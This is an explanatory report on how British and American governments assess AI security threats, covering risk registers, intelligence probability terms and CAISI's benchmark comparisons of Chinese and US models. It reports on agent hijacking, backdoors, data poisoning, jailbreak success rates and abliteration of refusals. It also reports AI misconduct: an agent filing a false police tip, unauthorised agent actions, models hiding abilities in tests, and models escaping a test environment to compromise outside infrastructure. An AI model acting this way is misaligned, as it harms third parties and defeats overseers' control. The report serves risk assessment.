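# How governments assess security and defence threats from AI systems

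## What counts as a security threat from an AI system

Since 2023 the United Kingdom and the United States have each run a public body that tests advanced AI systems for dangers to national security. The work now includes expert risk assessments, simulated cyberattacks, laboratory trials with untrained volunteers and mock attacks on the AI that armed forces use. Most of the public evidence comes from these two countries. Officials describe all of this as work on "threats" from AI, but the word covers several different dangers, and a test for one can be useless for another.

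Most of these tests examine a model, which is a program whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers called parameters or weights. A developer sets these numbers by training the program on very large amounts of text and other data. Officials use the term "frontier models" for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal with little human input. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), mentions an agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide.

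Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters that scan what users ask and what the model answers. The filters work only while the developer controls the computers that run the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, alter and run the model without the filters. Users can also remove the model's remaining safety controls, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains. One method, abliteration, edits the weights so that the model stops refusing.

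### Threat, hazard, vulnerability and risk

Suppose anyone can reach the controls of a town's pumping station over the internet with the factory-set password. The river beside the station is a hazard because it may flood. The password is a vulnerability, a weakness that can lead to harm. A gang is a threat if it extorts money from utilities, knows how to work such controls and can reach these ones. The risk combines how likely the pumps are to stop with how many homes would lose water, and for how long. Changing the password would lower the risk, even though the gang would still have its skill and motive. A flood wall would also lower the risk, but only the part that comes from the river.

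A threat in this sense needs an actor with capability, intent and opportunity. The closest official British wording is in the 2015 edition of the *National risk register of civil emergencies*, which weighs the willingness of individuals or groups to attack against their capability, "now and, as far as possible, over the next 5 years", and against the vulnerability of their targets. The register treats opportunity as part of the target's vulnerability.

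Official definitions of "hazard" vary. The UK Cabinet Office's *Glossary* (2012) for emergency planners uses the word only for accidental or natural events, while OPSS, the British product safety regulator, defines a hazard as any "potential source of harm", which would also include deliberate attackers. The narrower definition is more useful for AI because it distinguishes hazards from threats by intent. The Cabinet Office also uses "capability" to mean the defender's ability to respond and recover, whereas in a threat assessment the word refers to what the attacker is able to do.

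The risk register plots threats and hazards on separate charts and warns that their likelihood scales are not directly comparable, since analysts judge the likelihood of an attack more subjectively. They can use records of past floods to estimate the likelihood of another, but a gang planning an attack can change its mind.

Which of these terms applies to a model depends on who uses it and what happens. If the gang uses it, it adds to the gang's capability. If the water company installs it to run the pumps, it may be a vulnerability, because an outsider might trick it. If it shuts the pumps down because it misread a maintenance instruction, the event looks more like the flood than the extortion.

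### Four things officials mean by a threat from AI

| What officials mean | Place of the AI system | Whose intent matters | Tests that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People misuse a model | The attacker's tool | The user's | Capability evaluations, uplift trials, tests of safeguards |
| A rival state has strong models, or others come to depend on them | The rival's asset, or a channel for its influence | The rival government's | Comparisons on the same benchmarks; searches for backdoors and bias |
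| The AI that a country's own forces use has weaknesses | The target | An outside attacker's | Red-teaming, including agent hijacking and data poisoning |
| An agent acts without authorisation | The source of the harm | Nobody's, in the ordinary case | Tests of propensity, reviews of incidents |

For misuse, assessors want to know a model's full capabilities and how much it adds to what a person could do anyway. This addition, called uplift, is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when they use AI rather than other available means. Refusals can obscure the model's full capabilities, so developers frequently give the US testing centre versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026). A separate test with the safeguards on shows how easily an ordinary user could get the same help.

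Governments have two concerns about a rival state's models, and each needs different evidence. One is how capable the models are relative to domestic ones, which governments can estimate by comparing them on common benchmarks. The other is the risk of depending on a foreign model, which might slant its answers or contain a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off). A high benchmark score is not evidence for or against a backdoor.

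When a country's own forces adopt an AI system, they also have to defend it. Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now, warned that frontier models bring cyber vulnerabilities into defence use and that adversaries could extract sensitive data from the models' training. Testers look for such weaknesses through red-teaming, in which they play the adversary. For example, they may try agent hijacking, which means planting instructions in the data an agent reads so that it serves the attacker. Capability evaluations do not test for these weaknesses, and a model can be excellent at its job and still follow instructions in a malicious email.

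Unauthorised action by agents fits the older vocabulary worst. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) from In-Q-Tel, the investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, classes unauthorised decisions and user error as unintentional failures, and backdoors and data poisoning as intentional ones. By that classification, an agent that acts without authorisation is a hazard. But unlike a natural hazard, an agent may look for a way round a barrier, so defences designed for accidents can fail against it. The relevant test measures propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when it has the choice, and has to cover the whole task. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that checking whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake it made along the way.

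An incident can fall into more than one row. A hijacked military AI agent, for example, would involve an outsider's intent, a weakness in the country's own system, and an act that nobody on the owner's side had authorised.

### The bodies that do the testing, and their names

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 out of a taskforce it had set up earlier that year. On 14 February 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology renamed it the AI Security Institute. The change came with a partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science and technology organisation, and Khlaaf read it as a turn towards defence and national security uses. In *Our 2025 year in review*, AISI's director describes "a clearer, more focused remit" (Beaumont, 2025). The new name indicates AISI's priority more than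 the limits of its work, which is still broad. Besides cyber, chemical and biological testing, the work he lists for the year includes a benchmark for early signs of self-replication, methods for detecting models that hide their abilities during tests, a large study of AI persuasion, and research with Google DeepMind that extends to AI's effect on economic activity.

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute, which President Biden's executive order of 2023 created within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the list of tasks reproduced in MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* (2025), CAISI was to lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity,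 and chemical weapons", compare US and adversary systems, look for backdoors in adversaries' AI, and resist foreign regulation of American technology. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* (2025) judged its primary role "more or less the same" as before. Its emphasis had shifted by March 2026, when the five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for the centre included the spread of AI through the US economy, support for the adoption of American AI abroad and the tracking of competition with China.

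In late September 2026 an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". For now, the order defines the new term to cover the same technologies (TechRadar, *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, 2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn. The six tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeat the June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

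There were larger changes in the centre's management. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. In November the Associated Press reported that the centre had no permanent head, that officials had been told to report informally to a White House office, and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The last claim needs qualifying, because NIST has since announced guidance under the new name on handling incidents during training and evaluation. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described an instruction to stop publishing capability reports as early as June, but the centre released one in July.

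Other bodies have knowledge that a civilian testing centre lacks. The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, so it has some knowledge of what hostile hackers do. Defence laboratories such as Dstl know the military systems that AI would be built into. In the United States, universities, companies and non-profits run federally funded research and development centres for the government under long-term contracts. MITRE, a non-profit that runs several of these centres, also works with NIST on AI and maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems.

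### A capable model that anyone can download

On 16 June 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, a closed American model from February. Would GLM-5.2 be a threat if no intelligence service knew of any hostile group using it?

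The release is not a security threat by the definition above, because the case includes no actor with hostile intent. A commercial company's release of a product is poor evidence that China means to attack anyone. The release does change what hostile actors can do, including actors nobody has identified, and the change is permanent because no one can recall the copies. An assessor using the risk register's five-year horizon therefore has to consider who might want such a model by 2031, as well as who uses it today.

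The absence of known hostile users is also weaker evidence when people can download a model's weights. To run its tests, CAISI downloaded the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers, without using Z.ai's service. A criminal group could do the same, and Z.ai would have no record of what it asked the model to do. The developer of a closed model can look through its users' requests, which gives it some evidence of what people are trying to do, and can shut accounts.

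A useful assessment compares what an AI system offers a person with what that person could already get without it. If assessors looked at capability alone, every search engine and chemistry textbook would be a security concern. Before GLM-5.2, a model with similar cyber skills had been on the market for four months, but it ran on its developer's computers and behind its developer's safeguards. Much of what GLM-5.2 added was that level of skill without supervision. How much that matters depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work, and on how many of the people who want to do harm were held back by a lack of skill.

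The defensible finding is therefore that if a group with hostile aims took up this model, it could probably do certain things it could not do before. CAISI's assessment provides evidence about what the group could do. Its stated scope is capabilities, security and safeguards, and its stated sources are CAISI's own evaluations and the developer's published results. Neither source could show which groups intend to attack or whom they would target.

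### What a measure of capability leaves out

Assessors have good reasons to focus on what an AI system can do rather than on what people intend to do with it. People hide their intentions and can change them within days, and before a release there are no users to observe. Assessors can run a capability test before release, another team can repeat it, and it produces a numerical result. A government that assumes somebody hostile will try to misuse the system, and prepares for it, is also less likely to be surprised.

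A little arithmetic shows the cost. The expected number of successful attacks in a year is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds:

*successful attacks per year = attempts per year × chance of success per attempt*

The risk from attacks is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and the average harm of a success. The number of attempts depends mostly on attackers' intent. The chance of success depends on the target's vulnerability and the attacker's capability, which an AI model can increase. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises the chance of success from 10% to 30%. If attackers make one attempt every fifty years, the model adds an average of one successful attack every 250 years. If they make twenty attempts a year, it adds four a year. A test of how much the model raises the chance of success would give the same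 result in both cases, even though the added risk is a thousand times greater in the second.

A government that assesses only what an AI system can do cannot rank dangers or tell whom to deter or watch. It also cannot distinguish a defender who uses a model to find flaws in their own network from an intruder.

The result is not a dependable worst case, because real events may exceed it. When an attack becomes cheap and easy, it is more likely to succeed, and people who would not otherwise have tried it may do so. Tests can also underestimate what a model can do. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place and did not test copies with them removed. It describes its safeguard results as a lower bound because they cover only misuse through prompting. A user who alters the weights may get more out of the model than the testers did. Governments have to estimate the number of attempts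 from intelligence reporting, the record of past attacks and the judgement of people who study the groups concerned.

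## Expert judgement: likelihood, impact and intelligence assessments

Governments turn to expert judgement for questions that capability tests don't answer. In Britain, departments score each national risk for likelihood and impact, and intelligence analysts write assessments using a fixed set of probability words. Governments also buy studies from outside firms. The results depend heavily on who the experts are and exactly which question they answer.

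### How a national risk assessment works

The British government ranks the most serious risks to the country in an internal National Security Risk Assessment. The public version, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out on 14 July and covers 87 risks and 8 linked scenarios. Each risk's owner, usually a government department, is responsible for scoring it. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), officials draw up the list by consulting departments, government scientists, universities and industry.

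The owner starts by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely extremes. Under Cabinet Office guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the scenario should be "challenging yet plausible" and based on evidence such as intelligence reports, datasets or past events. Without this rule, officials might compare the mildest form of one risk with the most severe form of another. For a cyberattack on water infrastructure, which the government added to the register this year, one pump stopped for an hour would be too mild, and the failure of every waterworks nationwide on the same day would be too far-fetched. The owner might settle on a large region without tap water for several days. The scores then apply only to that scenario.

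Experts next judge how likely the scenario is and how much harm it would do. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives five bands for likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Impact scores run from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and are based on the most severe consequences across seven areas, including human welfare, essential services and the economy. Panels from industry, charities, universities and local bodies challenge the scores, partly to prevent groupthink, before officials place the risk on a matrix of likelihood against impact. For example, a pandemic in which an unknown pathogen causes symptoms in up to half the population is rated catastrophic, with a likelihood of 5–25%.

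Planners use a scenario's high position on the matrix to decide what to prepare for, but that position does not mean that officials expect the scenario to happen in that form. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA) 2025 edition* (2025) makes this point about the same method in public health.

Assessors look five years ahead for accidents and natural events, but only two years ahead for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. A 5% chance over two years is about a 12% chance over five if the yearly rate stays the same, so an attack and a flood in the same column of the matrix can have quite different yearly chances. The 2026 guide nevertheless puts both on one chart, which the 2015 register avoided.

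The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure like climate change, and assesses such risks by a separate method, so AI has no entry of its own on this matrix. The owners of sudden risks must also show how AI affects those risks. The guide gives the example of cyberattacks, which AI can make faster, more efficient and accessible to less skilled people. The published matrix does not show how much AI contributes to the score for a cyberattack.

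### The Australian study of general-purpose AI

Australia has no national risk assessment. In August 2025, Greg Sadler and colleagues at Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, published a survey that applied the British method to general-purpose AI. They asked 64 experts in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law about five threats. *Horizon 2* (2025), a Good Ancestors submission to the Australian government, gives the scores.

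The experts estimated the chance that each threat would cause at least "moderate" harm (roughly nine deaths or A$20 million in costs) in Australia within five years. They separately judged how severe the harm could be if it occurred. In the table, "likely" means a chance of 55% or more, and "high impact" means at least 41 deaths or A$200 million in costs.

| Threat | Meaning | Experts who rated moderate harm likely | Experts who rated the potential harm high impact | Experts who rated current measures inadequate |
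|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agent actions | An agent fails at the task its user set, or fabricates results | 71% | 48% | 78% |
| Unauthorised agent actions | An agent competently pursues a goal its user did not intend | 47% | 43% | 80% |
| Open-weight misuse | People strip the safeguards from a published model | 52% | 67% | 86% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | A model helps more people to make weapons or attack computers | 33% | 77% | 84% |
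| Loss of control | A developer can no longer control a model, for example because it copies itself | 18% | 74% | 93% |

The experts' top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, although they thought open-weight misuse was more likely and loss of control more severe. *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist by the study's authors, puts the likelihood of access to dangerous capabilities at 40–50% and of loss of control at 10–20%.

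The experts disagreed widely about severity. For loss of control, 54% chose "catastrophic", which means more than 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in costs, while about a quarter did not rate it even as high impact. For access to dangerous capabilities, 42% chose "catastrophic" and 35% chose one of the two levels below it. The likelihood ratings are also less firm than they appear. The median expert rated open-weight misuse as likely, but just 52% of the 64 who answered, or about 33 people, chose that rating or a higher one. If two of them had chosen the next rating down, the median would have dropped to a "realistic possibility".

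The study's most striking claim compares loss of control with pandemics in both likelihood and consequence, but its method differs from the British one in a way that undermines the comparison. The British figure of 5–25% is the chance of one defined scenario, in which up to half the population falls ill. The Australian figure of 10–20% is the chance of any loss of control that does at least moderate harm, including one that costs A$20 million and kills nobody. An expert could think such an event fairly likely and still think a catastrophe very unlikely. The comparison needs an estimate of the chance of a catastrophic loss of control, which the survey did not ask for.

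Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) went further in publicising the survey. It presented the 42% as experts who estimated that, without effective regulation, access to dangerous capabilities would kill over 1,000 Australians a year or cost over A$20 billion. The experts had rated how much harm the threat would cause if it occurred, and only a third of them thought even moderate harm likely. Good Ancestors also campaigns for an Australian AI Act and an AI safety institute, which is a reason for people outside the campaign to test its findings. The survey's firmest result is that experts mostly agreed existing measures were inadequate, even though they differed on likelihood and severity.

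Estimates from a larger panel are also open to question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing those of the group. The 272 participants judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% or more (1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85). The risks surely overlap, which lowers the figure, but if 85% is far too high, then either the overlap is large or some of the estimates are wrong.

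The survey may also over-represent people who worry about AI, because they may have been more willing to take part. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 participants came through a public self-nomination form and professional networks. A larger sample recruited in the same way would not correct for any such bias.

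### Intelligence assessments and their probability words

An intelligence assessment addresses more specific questions than a risk matrix, such as which groups will use a technology, for what, and by when. Analysts combine secret reporting with public information and state their judgements in words. One minister may take "a serious possibility" to mean 20% and another 70%, so the British and American intelligence communities have each defined their probability terms. The British scale comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for analysts across government, and the American one from Intelligence Community Directive 203 of 2015.

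| UK term | Approximate chance | US term | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | Likely | 55–80% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

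The same word can stand for different probabilities in the two countries. An American analyst may call an event with a 45% chance "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". The British phrase is easy to misread because it sounds like a warning about a remote event but means nearly even odds.

A probability doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a hacking group might also give a 50% chance that it will attack this year, but one intercepted message could change that estimate completely. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* therefore describes separate confidence ratings for how strong the basis for a judgement is and how easily the judgement might change. Under the common standards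 of the UK's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), analysts must also distinguish judgements that rest on information from those that rest only on assumptions.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on defence against cyberattacks, has published a good specimen. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* came out on 7 May 2025 and draws on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources. Its judgements cover most of the scale:

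- AI will *almost certainly* continue to make parts of cyber intrusion more effective and efficient, and so make attacks more frequent and intense.
- The spread of AI-enabled tools will *highly likely* give more states and other groups access to such methods.
- There is a *realistic possibility* that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, if defences lag or do not change.
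- Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are *unlikely* to 2027, and skilled people will need to stay involved.
- There is only a *remote chance* that everyone will have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027.

These judgements rest mostly on the speed of attacks. When a software company announces a flaw and releases a fix, attackers race to exploit the flaw before users install the fix. The time between announcement and exploitation had already shrunk to days, and NCSC analysts expected AI to shorten it further. They predicted a "digital divide" between protected and vulnerable systems, because organisations with AI-assisted defences may keep up but many others will not. They thought the most significant development would be AI's help in finding and exploiting such flaws, and that attackers would mainly improve existing methods rather than invent new ones.

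The published text gives no confidence rating for any of these judgements, so readers cannot tell whether the "unlikely" rating for automated attacks is based on intelligence about what hostile groups are building or on a general view of the technology. The judgement about critical systems is conditional, so it would be wrong to quote it as a 40–50% chance that those systems will become more vulnerable. The analysts also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which on their scale means a 55–75% chance of a development they had not foreseen.

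### Gladstone AI's report for the State Department

Before governments had many test results of their own, some paid outsiders to find out what people in the field thought. In late 2022 the US State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a small American company, to study the security risks of advanced AI under a $250,000 contract. Its team spoke to more than 200 people in government, research and the leading AI companies. The resulting report, *Defense in Depth*, appeared in March 2024 and did not represent the department's views.

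Gladstone AI concluded that people might use advanced AI as a weapon and that developers might lose control of it. In the worst case, it said, the result could threaten human survival. It recommended that Congress ban training models with more than a set amount of computing power. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the government was extremely unlikely to adopt that limit.

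Another objection was to the limit itself. A reader who commented on Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* expected chip companies to ask how anyone knew that a given amount of computation made a model dangerous, and to demand to see such a model. Interviews can show that many insiders are worried, and may bring out information that companies would not publish, but they could not answer that question, because a legal threshold has to be based on evidence of what models above and below it can do. In early 2024 the US testing centre was only months old and had little such evidence.

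### Can anyone predict threats?

On 21 November 2015 the House of Commons Defence Committee, which scrutinises the Ministry of Defence, criticised the government for sorting national security threats into tiers. Its central objection, quoted in Shephard Media's *UK threat assessment 'flawed'*, was that the method assumed the probability of a threat becoming real "can reliably be predicted". The committee accused ministers of "overconfidence", according to The Press and Journal's *Military flexibility not crisis prediction should underpin national defence strategy say MPs* (2015). In its own announcement, *Military flexibility, not crisis prediction, should underpin national strategy* (2015), it argued that Britain should build armed forces that can adapt to many kinds of crisis instead of trying to predict which one will come.

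The objection is a strong one, and AI makes it stronger. Nobody has a long record of AI-assisted attacks on power grids, and the technology changes between one assessment and the next. An attacker can also read the published register and choose a target that the government ranked low. Scores at the bottom of the register's scale are practically impossible to check, because a scenario with a chance below 0.2% in five years would occur on average less than once in 2,500 years. Nobody will learn from experience whether the score should have been 0.1% or 0.01%.

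Even flexible armed forces need a certain number of ships, engineers and cyber specialists, so a government that refuses to predict still has to guess which crises are more likely when it chooses those numbers. If officials record these guesses with probabilities and dates, others can check them later. For example, if analysts call twenty events "highly unlikely", between two and four should happen. If ten happen, the analysts are underestimating how likely these events are.

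Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives an event a 30% chance scores 0.49 if it happens and 0.09 if it does not, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. The average over many forecasts shows whether analysts do better than always answering 50%, but a single score is very weak evidence of how good a forecast was.

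The British government does revise its risk register. In the 2026 edition, it raised its impact rating for a failure of water infrastructure to "catastrophic" after further analysis. It also added a risk of "digital resilience failure", drawing on the global IT outage of July 2024. The committee could fairly object that this addition came two years after the outage. The government now accepts that it "cannot perfectly predict how risks will unfold" and prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. This brings it closer to the committee's advice, although it still ranks the risks.

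### Official forecasts beside later events

On 24 January 2024, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, whose forecasts for the following two years are now old enough to check. The analysts said they assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", their term for systems that would change society as a whole.

The NCSC judged that more advanced uses of AI in cyber operations were unlikely before 2025. In November 2024 Google announced that an AI agent had found a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw, in widely used software. The announcement shows that AI could do this before 2025, but it does not refute the judgement, because Google's researchers were looking for flaws in order to fix them, while the NCSC was forecasting what attackers would do.

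The forecast about unskilled criminals fared worse. The NCSC's analysts wrote that any uplift in making malware and finding vulnerabilities would "highly likely" go only to groups that were already capable. According to Good Ancestors, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported in August 2025 that a criminal with only basic coding skills had sold ransomware generated with AI. One criminal is weak evidence of a trend, and "highly likely" allows for the forecast to be wrong in 10–20% of cases. However, the NCSC's document was inconsistent on this point. The ransomware case fits its table of uplift better than its text, because the table gave novices a "moderate" gain in tools such as malware, from a low base, and organised crime groups only a "minimal" one.

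The analysts expected attackers to need good training data, expertise and money for sophisticated uses of AI until 2025, but saw a realistic possibility that these would matter less over time as better models spread. The open-weight release of GLM-5.2 in June 2026 supports that possibility, since its users do not have to gather training data or pay for the training, though it is harder to say how much expertise they still need.

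Other judgements are almost impossible to score. The analysts said that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks, but they gave no baseline and no way to separate AI's effect from other causes. Attacks might have risen mostly for other reasons, or fallen by less than they would have without AI. The 2025 assessment does not resolve this, because the NCSC could judge only that attackers were "almost certainly already using AI" to improve their methods.

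The NCSC's May 2025 judgement that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely to 2027, meaning a 25–35% chance, is the hardest to assess. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. If this counts as a fully automated advanced attack, the event happened within fourteen months of the forecast. That would be a poor result for one forecast, but even a well-calibrated analyst should expect some events given those odds to happen. The NCSC did not define "advanced", and it was writing about hostile groups, so a strict scorer could leave the forecast open. The accompanying claim that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop" is harder to defend, because it concerns what the technology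 can do without them.

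## Measuring capability and comparing rival countries' models

The NCSC's claim that attackers would still need skilled people depended on what AI models can do, and testers can measure much of that directly. Most capability evaluations use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. CAISI uses them to compare American and Chinese models. Its 2026 reports reduce each model's results to one score and express the gap between the two countries' models in months.

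### Nineteen benchmarks and no single answer

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI published its first large comparison on 30 September 2025, testing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance.

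In the same evaluation, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than the American models to follow malicious instructions. That model also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round refusals, compared with 8% for the American models.

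Readers can check separate results like these one by one, but often cannot use them to rank the models. In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model scored higher than Anthropic's Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions (84% to 79%) and on two maths tests, but lower on both cyber tests and on repairing software (56% to 67%). CAISI concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones, though the results did not show by how much.

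### How the scoring model works

To get a single score, CAISI adapted item response theory, which psychologists developed for marking exams. If two pupils sit different papers, their marks are comparable only if the examiner knows which paper was harder. Item response theory estimates the ability of the pupils and the difficulty of the questions at the same time. CAISI treats AI models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions, and uses the simplest version of the theory:

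*p = σ(θ − δ)*

Here *p* is the chance that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1:

*σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))*

When ability equals difficulty, *x* is 0 and the chance is 50%. The chance rises to 73% when ability is 1 above difficulty and to 88% when it is 2 above. It falls to 27% when ability is 1 below difficulty.

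The fitting estimates θ and δ from a table of each model's result on each task. A computer tries values for every ability and difficulty, calculates the chance of success they imply for each model on each task, and adjusts the values until the predictions match the results as closely as possible. A model gets a high θ by solving tasks that other models fail. It does not need to attempt every task, because the fit can estimate how it would have done on the rest.

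The formula also gives a simple way to compare two models. The odds of success, *p / (1 − p)*, equal *e^(θ − δ)*. When one divides one model's odds on a task by another's, the difficulty δ cancels out, so the ratio is the same for every task. CAISI converts abilities to a points scale like the Elo ratings of chess players, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds:

*ratio of odds = 10^(gap in points / 400)*

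If every task counted equally, benchmarks with many tasks would dominate the overall score. SWE-Bench Verified, which tests software repair, has 489 problems in CAISI's version, while one of the maths tests has 30. CAISI therefore weighted five domains equally (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics), and weighted the benchmarks within each domain equally. These weights reflect a judgement about what matters, and a defence ministry might reasonably give school maths contests less weight than hacking.

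Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a similar method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. The main difference, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is that Epoch fits abilities and difficulties to scores on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks.

### A worked example: DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on 1 May. The results for V4 and two American models follow.

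| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
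| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| **Overall score** | | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **800 ± 28** |

GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4, so its odds of solving any given task should be about 14 times as good (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If DeepSeek solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and GPT-5.5's should be about 14 to 1, or a 93% chance. On a harder task that DeepSeek solves 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61% of the time.

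The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap is 460 points, plus or minus about 40, and the ratio of odds is between about 11 and 18. In a NIST report on benchmark statistics, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue for explicit statistical models, partly because such models give better estimates of this uncertainty.

An odds ratio of 14 is consistent with GPT-5.5's lead of only a few percentage points on several benchmarks in the table, partly because the ratio applies to single tasks, while each percentage is an average over easy and hard ones. If DeepSeek solved half of a benchmark's tasks 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, it would average 50%. With 14 times the odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would average only about 56%, because it would have almost no room to improve on the easy half and would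 still usually fail on the hard half.

The trend chart in the evaluation drew on 16 benchmarks and 35 models, but CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 on only the nine benchmarks in the table. Two of these are held-out, meaning their owners keep the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. CAISI built one of them, PortBench. The ARC Prize Foundation runs the other, ARC-AGI-2, although a few outside parties may have seen the questions that CAISI used. CAISI chose its suite of benchmarks before it saw the results. It ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings. Because a faulty installation can lower a model's scores, CAISI also reproduced the company's own result on GPQA-Diamond.

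### From points to months

CAISI put DeepSeek V4's lag at "about 8 months" because it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that much earlier. CAISI's chart generalises this comparison, with release dates on the horizontal axis and capability on the vertical. Under the rules in CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2, a model counts as frontier if it is more capable than every earlier model from the same country. CAISI fits a straight line through each country's frontier models, starting with OpenAI's o1, and measures the lag as the horizontal distance between the lines.

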